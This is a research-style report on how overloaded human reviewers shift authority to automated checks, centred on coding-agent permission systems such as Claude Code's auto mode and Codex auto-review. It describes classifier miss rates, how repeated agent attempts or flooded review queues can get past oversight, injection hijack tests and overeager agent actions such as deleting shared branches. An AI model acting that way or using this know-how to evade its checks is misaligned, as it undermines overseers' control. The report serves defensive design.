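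A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the prospect of a halt affects prices beforehand. Optimists value a share at $110 and pessimists at $90, and it normally trades at $100. If everyone knows that a halt would take the price to $90, a 10 per cent chance of a halt lowers today's price to about $99, and a 50 per cent chance lowers it to $95. Each drop brings the price closer to the threshold that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely and lowers the price again, so small pieces of bad news have large effects. In the full model, volatility rises steeply near the threshold and trading surges.

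According to Chen and colleagues, halts hurt investors who trade to spread their risks, but they can help when much of the trading comes from mistaken beliefs.

Evidence from real markets is mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews studies of fixed daily price limits and finds no consensus. A study of American Treasury bond futures found that prices tended to reverse near the limit, while a study of Korean shares found a magnet effect. Chen and colleagues report market data that support their model. The rush to the second threshold in China in 2016 looks like a magnet effect. That year, an American advisory subcommittee cited Chinese evidence when it proposed raising the first US threshold from 7 to 10 per cent.

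The exchanges' study of March 2020 found no magnet effect, and the SEC kept the threshold at 7 per cent. The study's argument rests partly on what the index did after each halt, when it kept falling and settled at levels unrelated to 7 or 13 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the theory is mostly about what happens before a halt. Three of the four halts also came so early that traders had little chance to rush to trade before them. The more useful evidence is that the index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March and then turned back, and fell 12.18 per cent on 16 March without going on to 13. A strong magnet effect should have pulled it to the threshold on at least one of those days. So the effect probably exists in some markets and is weak in others, and thresholds set close together, as China's were, seem to make it worse.

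Evidence from simulations is limited. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that price limits and circuit breakers were about equally good at preventing a fall in a simulated market, if they had the same limits. But the simulation dealt with falls caused by mistaken orders. According to the paper, the result might differ when a breaker is triggered by an index, because some traders hurry to sell as the index nears the threshold.

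The same thing can happen outside finance, because it only requires people to know where the threshold is and care about what happens beyond it. Moderators who see 48 posts waiting, and know that the classifier takes over above 50, may rush the next few to keep control. Their worst reviews would then come just before the handover. Someone who wants the handover could also flood the queue on purpose. Keeping the threshold secret would reduce the rush, but the handover would then surprise the people who have to work with it. A gradual rule is better where possible. In Wang and Rachev's design, the bar for review rises a little with each waiting post, so there is no single threshold to stay under.

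### What a pause costs

A halt prevents people from selling when they need to, for instance to repay a loan, and it leaves everyone else without a current price they need to know. *Critical Market Crashes* also notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and some of the largest losses. This is a reason not to expect much protection from breakers, though it doesn't show that they caused the losses.

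A fifteen-minute delay still does most investors little harm. The companies whose shares they own are much the same at 10:15 as they were at 10:00, whereas by then an incoming missile would have arrived and a grid short of power would have collapsed. A halt late in the afternoon could do more harm by disrupting the close at 4:00 p.m., when traders settle the day's final prices. Under the American rule, exchanges therefore let trading continue after 3:25 p.m. through a fall of 7 or even 13 per cent, and halt it only at 20 per cent.

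## AI agents: replacing people who approve too many requests

A trading halt stops trading algorithms so that people can catch up. On a much smaller scale, AI agents that write software have similarly paused before each risky step until the user allows it. During 2026, the makers of several agents began to pass most of these approvals to a second AI model, mainly because users no longer read the requests properly.

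### How an agent asks for permission

A coding agent repeatedly plans a step, uses a tool to carry it out and reads the result. To fix a failing test, it might read some files, run the test, edit the code and run the test again. Reading a project file changes nothing, so the agent can usually do that without approval, but editing files, running commands and connecting to the internet can do damage. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it shows the user most of these actions and waits for approval before taking them.

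Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that Amazon's coding agent Kiro asked permission before 15.8 per cent of its tool calls in a sample week. At that rate, Kiro would interrupt the user about 32 times during a task with 200 tool calls.

An agent that waits for each answer never has more than one request outstanding, so a count of waiting requests would show no backlog, however poor the answers became. The user is under pressure because the agent sits idle while they check a command, and every minute of checking delays their own work.

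Many requests are also hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The user would have to read the script before deciding whether to approve it.

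### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 per cent. Kiro users approved 97.1 per cent. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that a reviewer is saturated. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all commands. An automated reviewer at OpenAI approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives, even though it does not get tired.

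What users do to avoid the requests is better evidence. In June 2026, 43 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python without asking, and another 5 per cent allowed every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether. At Amazon, 13.4 per cent of Kiro sessions started with every tool trusted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain enough. (Some reports involved both.)

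Participants in the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. This complicates the idea that an agent should earn autonomy through its record, because many approvals from a tired user are weak evidence that the agent was reliable.

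CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. But a user who stops approving each action may still be paying attention. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others and also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them had probably switched from checking every step in advance to watching the work and stepping in.

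### Anthropic's test of people against an automated check

Anthropic measured the quality of approvals directly in a study published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check.

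The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The people caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so requiring both a person and the check to approve every command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

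Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. We would expect this pattern from approval fatigue. But Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous request at random. Testers who clicked quickly may have reached 50 requests more often, in which case part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

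Fatigue also explains only a small part of the gap between people and the check. If every tester had done as well as testers did early on, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, still far below 937. Hard-to-read prompts, lack of interest in the project or lack of expertise could each have contributed, and fewer requests would not fix any of these.

The setting limits what the study can show about ordinary use. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose files were at risk. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each person faced only one dangerous command. The published results also omit how often the testers or the check refused safe commands, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands.

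Anthropic was also assessing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who adopted the automated check completed about 25 per cent more code changes. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these weaknesses to easily explain. The study is good evidence that the check does better than people who click through requests, but it doesn't show how the check compares with someone who reads each command carefully.

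### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check.

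These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs overall. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automated ones, about six manual sessions and seven automated ones would be seriously harmful, which would reverse the comparison. These flagging rates are hypothetical because Anthropic did not publish the real ones. Users also chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

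### Plans instead of single actions

Claude Code users rejected only 3 per cent of permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. A plan describes the whole task before the agent changes any code, for example which files it will edit and in what order. The contrast suggests that people still exercise judgement when they can understand the decision, and it supports a different remedy for saturation, asking people for fewer and larger decisions.

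The difference in rejection rates makes the case for this look stronger than it is. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the design, and sending a plan back is a normal part of improving it. A permission request usually concerns a small step towards something the user has already asked for. Anthropic's study planted no dangerous step in a plan, so it doesn't show whether users would have caught one.

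A plan also leaves out details that matter. An agent could carry out a sensible step, such as "Remove the old test data", with a command that deletes the wrong folder. Experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, according to research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi. Someone or something therefore has to check that the agent's actions stay within the plan.

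Claude Code now combines the two approaches. When a user approves a plan, the first option on the menu also turns on the automated check for the actions that follow. This division seems sensible, since the user decides what the agent should do and the check screens for dangerous ways of doing it. But it makes the plan more important, because approving it may be the user's last decision before the work is finished.

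A designer can also reduce the number of approval decisions by running the agent in a sandbox, where its commands can reach only certain files and usually not the internet. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval because they can do only limited harm. This gives the agent more authority, but the limits do not depend on anyone judging each command.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls its automated check auto mode. In the version it described in March 2026, actions passed through three tiers:

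1. **Safe tools and user rules.** The agent may read files, search them and use anything the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent may change the project's own files, because the user can review and reverse those changes later.
3. **Everything else.** A second AI model, the classifier, decides on commands, internet access, changes outside the project and similar actions.

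The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully and makes the final decision. Neither stage receives the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent, or hostile instructions hidden in a web page it has read, from persuading the classifier to approve an action.

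| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts unnecessary blocks by about 95 per cent, but it also lets through a greater number of dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because users would go back to turning off all protection if the check interrupted them too often.

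An agent's action is overeager when it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a project, and the agent tried to delete the shared copies on the server. The 17 per cent miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 examples. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

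This kind of mistake is hard to remove because the answer depends on what the user meant. Users can also be wrong about what they have permitted. The August study used obviously dangerous commands, which may be why the classifier missed only 11 per cent of them. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action, and in August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

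The August version has something like a safety cap for some actions. The classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### A standing transfer

Auto mode is a response to saturation, but the user's workload does not trigger it. It does not measure how long the user takes to answer or how many requests they have seen, so it treats a developer who has just started work the same as one who has already answered two hundred requests. Anthropic presumes saturation from how its users behave in general, and transfers authority for the whole session.

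Anthropic made auto mode the default in stages. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed it as the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, in recent versions of Claude Code. Users can still switch to manual mode, and organisations can turn auto mode off.

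A standing transfer of authority keeps control from switching back and forth, but a rested user with time to read the commands must opt in to receive them. Most people may lose little from this, since even fresh testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands. An expert who would have read every command would lose more.

Auto mode's one built-in trigger returns authority to the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users cannot change these limits. At the March error rate, ordinary work would produce twenty mistaken blocks only after about 5,000 actions, so a session that reaches either limit sooner probably has a real problem. The agent may be trying to do something it should not, or the classifier may lack information about the organisation's systems.

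The limit matters because an agent that keeps trying has more chances to get past the check. If each new attempt had an independent 11 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 69 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since the classifier is likely to judge similar commands alike, but further attempts still raise the risk that one gets through.

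A weakness of this hand-back is that it returns the decision to the people whose poor decisions justified auto mode. In the August study, testers approved 800 of the 937 commands (85 per cent) that the check blocked. A rare request that follows several blocks should get more attention than the fiftieth routine one, but Anthropic has published no test of whether it does. The hand-back is also brief, because auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action.

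Some runs have no user to hand control back to, such as when a company schedules an agent to work overnight. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit. By late November, it instead refused the action and let the agent continue. This keeps a mistaken block from wasting a night's work, but it also means a persistent agent no longer has to stop at the limit.

### OpenAI's auto-review and Amazon's Kiro

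OpenAI released a similar feature, auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and an action that would leave the sandbox needs approval. With auto-review turned on, a separate AI agent gives or refuses that approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

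| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox with no review | 9,280 |
| Needed approval to leave the sandbox | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewing agent | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped for the user | 3 |

The user would have answered 720 requests in manual mode but answers three with auto-review, which is where OpenAI gets its figure of roughly 200 times fewer stops. But the sandbox had already handled 93 per cent of the actions before the reviewing agent was involved. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation therefore advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first.

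OpenAI describes auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox keeps the same limits. This accurately describes the software's settings. But auto-review does give the machine more authority as this report defines it, because Codex can now leave the sandbox without a person's prior consent.

The reviewing agent sees more than Anthropic's classifier does, including the results of Codex's tools. These results help it judge what a command will do, but they can also contain hostile text. In OpenAI's tests, the agent refused 90.3 per cent of artificial overeager actions. Anthropic's classifier refused 83 per cent of real ones, but in a different and much smaller set, so the two figures do not show which check is better.

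In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs, paid by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack each of several agents with hidden instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against Codex with auto-review. The Claude models resisted nearly all of the attacks even without auto mode, so the result is only weak evidence of how well Anthropic's classifier works. For Codex, auto-review cut the attacks' success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent, a reduction of about 69 per cent, whereas in OpenAI's own tests it refused 99.3 per cent of injection attacks. OpenAI updated auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

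Amazon's Kiro gained a check of this kind in November 2026, off by default. Besides allowing or blocking an action, the reviewing model can ask the user when it is unsure. In a week of internal use, the model settled about 97 per cent of the actions it reviewed without involving the user, sent about 2 per cent to the user and blocked fewer than 1 per cent.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
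| What the AI reviewer checks | Actions outside the first two tiers | Actions that would leave the sandbox | Actions that no user rule covers |
| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | 3 steps in a row |
| What happens at the limit | The program asks the user | The agent's current turn stops | The program asks the user |

All three limits count the machine's blocked actions rather than the user's decisions. No major coding agent appears to change the machine's authority in response to a live measure of the reviewer's load. Turan's gate would do this, but it remains a proposal. Anthropic's Claude Code team does adjust human review of finished code according to results. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, write that the team aims for the least human review time that does not increase incidents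 or the number of changes it has to undo. The team can therefore measure whether less review does harm, but only after the harm has occurred.

OpenAI warns that auto-review does not guarantee security. It examines only requests to act outside the sandbox, and an agent hiding its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless. OpenAI revised one of its review checks in October 2026 after two internal tasks exposed ways to disrupt the monitoring of its coding agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

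### Designing agents around the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers should fix the conditions in which people oversee agents. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal, follow fast-moving technical detail and judge whether each step is safe, all at once. Repeated approvals encourage quick, habitual answers. Over months, people who delegate the work also lose the practice that would help them notice when it goes wrong.

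The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the last part of this argument in 1983, calling it an irony of automation. The better an automatic system works, the less its operators do, and the less prepared they are for the rare failure they have to handle. Auto mode fits this description closely, since its users may see no requests for hours and then get one that a classifier has blocked three times.

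Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor approvals could affect the agent itself, since developers often train and evaluate models on how users respond. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals would reward plans with those qualities, making careful review even harder. They present this as a risk, not a measured effect. Using an automated reviewer does not remove this risk, because an agent trained on that reviewer's decisions could learn what gets past it.

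Their remedies include:

- **Friction.** Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Fewer, better decisions.** The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. Automatic checks deal with whatever needs no judgement.
- **Monitoring of the overseer.** Software watches for signs such as falling review times with a constant approval rate. An organisation could also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break.
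- **Rest and practice.** Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- **Separate roles.** The person who approves an action is not the person who benefits from it.

Several of these would take little effort, and automatic checks and grouped decisions would work with what Anthropic and OpenAI have built. The main disagreement is over which comparison justifies a handover. Anthropic compared its classifier with people answering one-line requests in the middle of other work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that such requests help cause the inattention. Inagaki's takeoff experiments included a better display, but Anthropic's study had no group with better prompts, such as ones stating what a command would delete and whether the user could recover it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing this kind of information.

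Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks and rotation, but these could at best restore people to how they perform when fresh, and the fresh testers in the same study missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. Changing the requests themselves could help more. How much more is unknown, because Mitchell and colleagues support their argument with earlier research and do not test their remedies on agents.

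The paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine offers results for a person to judge, while an agent acts as though the person has already authorised it. The second is that better tools and explanations would help. The paper agrees, but points out that explanations can also create misplaced trust and that no interface fixes a shift that is too long. The third is that better-behaved models will soon make oversight unnecessary, which the paper rejects because it relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. The paper also acknowledges that users may dislike designs that make them more careful. Many Claude Code users had already turned off the checks, so adding friction to every action would probably drive more of them to do so. Friction makes more sense for the few actions that could do lasting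 damage.

### Systems of many agents

One user may run several agents at once, and an agent may start others, called subagents, to do parts of a task, so the activity people have to oversee grows with the number of agents. If each agent makes 100 tool calls an hour and asks permission for 15.8 per cent of them, as Kiro did, a user who takes 15 seconds to answer each request will spend about four minutes an hour on each agent.

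| Agents | Requests per hour | Time needed to answer them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 79 | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 158 | 40 minutes |
| 16 | 253 | 63 minutes |

With sixteen agents, ρ is just above one, so the user is saturated even with no other work to do. Because each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue can never exceed sixteen requests. The overload would show up as idle agents, or as a user who starts answering in five seconds instead of fifteen. Rushed answers are more dangerous than idle agents and harder to notice. Reid and colleagues warn that this kind of saturation can continue unnoticed long before any failure gets through.

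Adding agents also makes each decision harder. The reasons for an action may be spread across messages among several agents, so no single log contains them all. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents hand off work in a standard, readable form that includes the goal, sender, receiver and task. A reviewer can then see where a request came from without reconstructing the whole exchange.

An automated check faces a similar problem, because a subagent sees instructions from the agent that started it as instructions from the user, so almost anything it does can appear authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore examines the task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It also checks the subagent's actions along the way and reviews its work at the end, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If the final review finds a problem,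 the first agent still receives the results with a warning, and that agent, rather than a person, decides what to do with them.

Reid and colleagues propose a true load trigger for these systems. An organisation would set the maximum number of reviews one person can sustain in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. It would track how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the agents. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause the less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Automated rules may handle low-risk, reversible actions at any time, but they may not take over other actions just because reviewers are busy.

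This trigger limits the machine when its reviewers are saturated, whereas auto mode gives it more authority for the same reason. Most office and software work can tolerate such pauses, but organisations adopt agents for speed, so they may be tempted to set the limit higher than their reviewers can manage. Reid and colleagues also recommend reserving some decisions for people even when a machine could make them, so that reviewers stay in practice.

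## How saturation can be manufactured, and how to design against it

If an AI system gains authority whenever the queue for human review is long, anyone who can lengthen the queue can get the system more authority. Saturation is manufactured when a party that gains from the resulting change of authority causes it, on purpose or through incentives. The reviewers really are saturated, so measuring their workload more accurately doesn't solve the problem. The designer also has to know where the work came from and why too few people were available to do it.

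A review queue can outgrow its reviewers because of:

- **An outside attacker**, who wants the machine to allow something that a reviewer would have refused.
- **The supervised system itself**, which sends more requests than its task needs and then works with less supervision.
- **An employer who understaffs review**, saves the wages, and relies on the handover to keep work moving.
- **Ordinary growth**, which nobody intended as a way to change who decides.

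The employer's case fits the definition even if no manager planned a handover, because the employer saves money by leaving a post unfilled. Ordinary growth does not fit it, though the queue is just as long. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, describes how saturation happens without bad intent. Reviewers or their organisations are responsible for any errors, review capacity grows slowly, and a large group of people can submit more material with little effort. Once the volume stays above capacity, review continues in name only.

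### What it takes to set off a trigger

Suppose reviewers clear 60 requests an hour, 50 normally arrive, and the machine takes over when 30 are waiting. Starting from an empty queue, someone who wants a handover within t hours has to add

30 + (60 − 50) × t

requests. Thirty of them fill the queue, and the rest use up the reviewers' spare capacity.

| Time taken | Extra requests needed |
|---|---|
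| 5 minutes | 31 |
| 15 minutes | 33 |
| 1 hour | 40 |
| 3 hours | 60 |

A sudden flood needs the fewest requests but is the easiest to notice. About 46 requests would arrive in those 15 minutes, 33 of them extra. A few requests are usually waiting already, so slightly fewer extra ones would be enough.

The extra authority that the sender triggers lasts more than a moment. Suppose the machine then decides half of the normal requests alone until only ten are waiting. Reviewers now receive 25 requests an hour and clear 60, so the queue takes about 34 minutes to fall from 30 to 10. The machine decides about 14 requests alone in that time, and an attacker may care about only one of them.

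An employer can reach the same threshold without any extra requests by not replacing a reviewer who leaves. If 50 requests arrive each hour and five reviewers clear 12 each, losing one reviewer cuts capacity from 60 an hour to 48. The queue then grows by two an hour and reaches 30 after 15 hours of work. Keeping five reviewers while requests grow by 5 per cent a month would have a similar effect, because arrivals would pass 60 an hour in the fourth month.

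### Three changes to the rule

**Ignoring the beneficiary's own requests.** If the sender's requests do not count towards the 30, a 15-minute flood fails, because only about 12 other requests arrive in that time. A longer flood can still work if reviewers take requests in order of arrival. If the sender adds 100 requests over an hour, 150 arrive in total, reviewers clear 60, and 90 remain. A third of those 90 come from other people, which makes 30, so the trigger fires. To prevent this, reviewers have to keep the sender's requests in a separate queue and deal with everyone else's first, but then the sender's urgent requests wait the longest.

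**A quota for each source can stop any one of them from saturating the reviewer.** Suppose the 50 normal requests come from ten sources that send five an hour each, and no source may send more than two in any 15 minutes. One source can then add at most three requests an hour, which is well within the reviewer's spare capacity. If all ten sent as many as they could, the queue would reach 30 in an hour and a half. But someone who opened 17 new accounts could still bring the queue to 30 in 15 minutes, so the quota works only if new accounts are hard to get.

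**Pausing work instead of delegating it.** If new work stops when 30 requests are waiting, a flood of requests gives the AI system no extra authority, and reviewers clear the queue in half an hour. But anyone who wants to disrupt the organisation can stop its work by sending 33 requests. Pausing only the source that sent too many requests avoids most of this harm.

### Attacks by overload outside AI

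People have overloaded defences, markets and login systems on purpose, but the overload has rarely moved authority from a person to a machine.

| Attack | What it overloads | Whether authority changed |
|---|---|---|
| Massed drones with decoys | Weapons and the people who choose targets | No reported change in Ukraine |
| Message flooding in markets | Trading systems | No |
| Login-approval flooding | People | Yes, when a user approved the request |
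| Manipulated electricity demand (simulated) | The grid's reserves | No, relays used authority they already had |

#### Drones and decoys

Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in December 2025, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). Of these, 3,065 were strike drones and the rest were decoys. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimates that Ukraine intercepted 81 per cent of that month's drones and that 987 got through its defences.

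Decoys work because they are cheap and hard to recognise. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* prices a decoy at $2,000 to $3,000 and a strike drone at $50,000 to $70,000, and reports that Ukrainian air defences cannot tell them apart. At those prices, Russia could send at least 16 decoys for the price of one strike drone. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* prices strike drones lower, at $20,000 to $50,000, and reports that Russia has often accepted losing more than 75 per cent of its drones in order to wear down the defence.

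These attacks strain people as well as weapons. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* describes defenders who often have to choose which drones in a swarm to engage. According to CEPA's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West*, Russia often times its drone salvos to coincide with missiles, which forces the defence to divert resources. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* found that drones came to hit their targets close to 20 per cent of the time, a significant rise on the previous year. The drones and tactics also changed, so this figure does not show how much the number of drones alone contributed. Ukraine also launches large drone attacks. In November 2026, Moscow reported an overnight attack by 1,336 Ukrainian drones, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026).

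None of these accounts describes a crew giving a machine more authority because of decoys. Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in 1991 because Scuds arrived too fast, and nothing suggests that Iraq wanted them to. But an enemy who knew that a crew would switch to automatic fire above a certain number of tracks could use decoys to trigger the switch, and would gain if the machine then fired at decoys or friendly aircraft.

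Automatic fire also solves only the human part of the problem. An essay on naval warfare in the newsletter warfaremastery estimates that a carrier group could hold about 700 air-defence missiles. Even if every interceptor hit, an attack with 1,000 missiles would leave 300 unopposed. The estimate is crude, but the supply of interceptors is finite, and a machine that cannot recognise decoys may use them up sooner than a crew would.

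#### Message flooding in markets

Quote stuffing means sending and cancelling orders in such large numbers that other traders' systems slow down. *Quote Stuffing*, a study in the journal *Financial Management*, found intense bursts of orders and cancellations in more than 74 per cent of securities listed on US exchanges in 2010. During the bursts, trading cost more and prices moved more. The study identified the bursts by their intensity, so it does not prove that anyone meant to cause delay.

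Ordinary growth in cancellations makes it harder to judge whether a flood is deliberate. A later paper with the same title, *Quote Stuffing* (2017), reports that in one exchange's data, cancellations rose from 28 per completed trade in 2008 to 84 in 2013. A threshold that marked an obvious flood in 2008 might have flagged normal trading in 2013.

Exchanges deal with this partly through rules on conduct. CME Group's *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026) explains a rule against sending messages intended to overload or delay the systems of the exchange or other participants, or reckless messages that could disrupt the exchange. Officials can infer intent from behaviour, such as the number of orders and the trader's past activity, and they do not accept ignorance as a defence to reckless conduct. Traders must also take reasonable steps to prevent accidents. Nasdaq (2021) records that in 2014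 several exchanges and FINRA, which regulates American brokers, fined the trading firm Citadel Securities $800,000 for weak controls, including failing to monitor message levels. The finding concerned the firm's supervision and did not establish that it had tried to flood anyone.

This approach would suit AI agents, because an agent's intent is hard to prove. An organisation could hold the agent's operator responsible for failing to control the number of requests, whatever caused them.

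#### Login approvals

Many organisations ask users to enter a password and then approve the login on their phones. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger these requests repeatedly and hope that the user approves one. IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024) reports that Microsoft saw about 6,000 such attempts a day.

When attackers send a user multi-factor authentication (MFA) requests, approving one lets them in, so this is the clearest case in which a burden on people changed who had access. But the number of requests seems to matter less than the usual name, "MFA fatigue", suggests. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* examined 15,000 of these attacks from June 2023 to May 2024. Users accepted 5 per cent of them, and most of those users had received between one and five requests. Very few had received 20 to 50. Attempts in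 the US peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people were logging in anyway.

Repetition alone could explain much of this. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that about 1 per cent of users accept a simple request on the first try. If each request had an independent 1 per cent chance of being accepted, a user would accept at least one of five requests 4.9 per cent of the time, even without tiring. The two companies' figures cover different users and years, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, because most of these attacks involve only a handful of requests, a trigger based on long queues would miss them.

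Microsoft responded with number matching, which requires the user to enter a number shown on the login screen instead of just tapping to approve. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching* explains that sending more requests no longer works, because a user who did not start the login can't see the number. Weinert reports that number matching, together with details about the login's location and the app, eliminated these attacks in Microsoft's studies of live customers. Microsoft later made number matching compulsory for these notifications, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*. Weinert also recommends automatically requiring a new password after suspicious attempts, which prevents the attacker from sending more requests.

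This defence adds a few seconds to each login for honest users. It does not transfer easily to AI agents, because a number can show that the user started a login but not that an agent's command is safe.

#### Manipulated demand on power grids

An attacker could hijack many high-power devices connected to the internet, such as car chargers, and suddenly raise demand on a power grid. The evidence for this risk comes from simulations. In one example from *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids* (2023), demand rose above what the running generators could supply, and relays across the network disconnected customers. The relays acted within their settings, but the attacker chose when they acted, without having to overload an operator.

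An attacker would need to control a great deal of power to trigger load shedding, which begins in continental Europe when the grid's frequency falls to 49 hertz. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites a calculation that this would take between 2 and 3.5 times the reserve that the grid keeps for steadying its frequency. In the test grid that *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025) simulated, a sudden 12 per cent rise in demand lowered the frequency to 49.17 hertz, just above the threshold, before it recovered to 49.8.

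Earlier studies found that existing protection would prevent an attack from causing large-scale harm, but *MaDIoT 2.0* argues that an attacker who knew more about the state of the grid could do more damage. Even successful protection leaves some customers without power, so *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) counts controlled load shedding among the effects an attack could still have.

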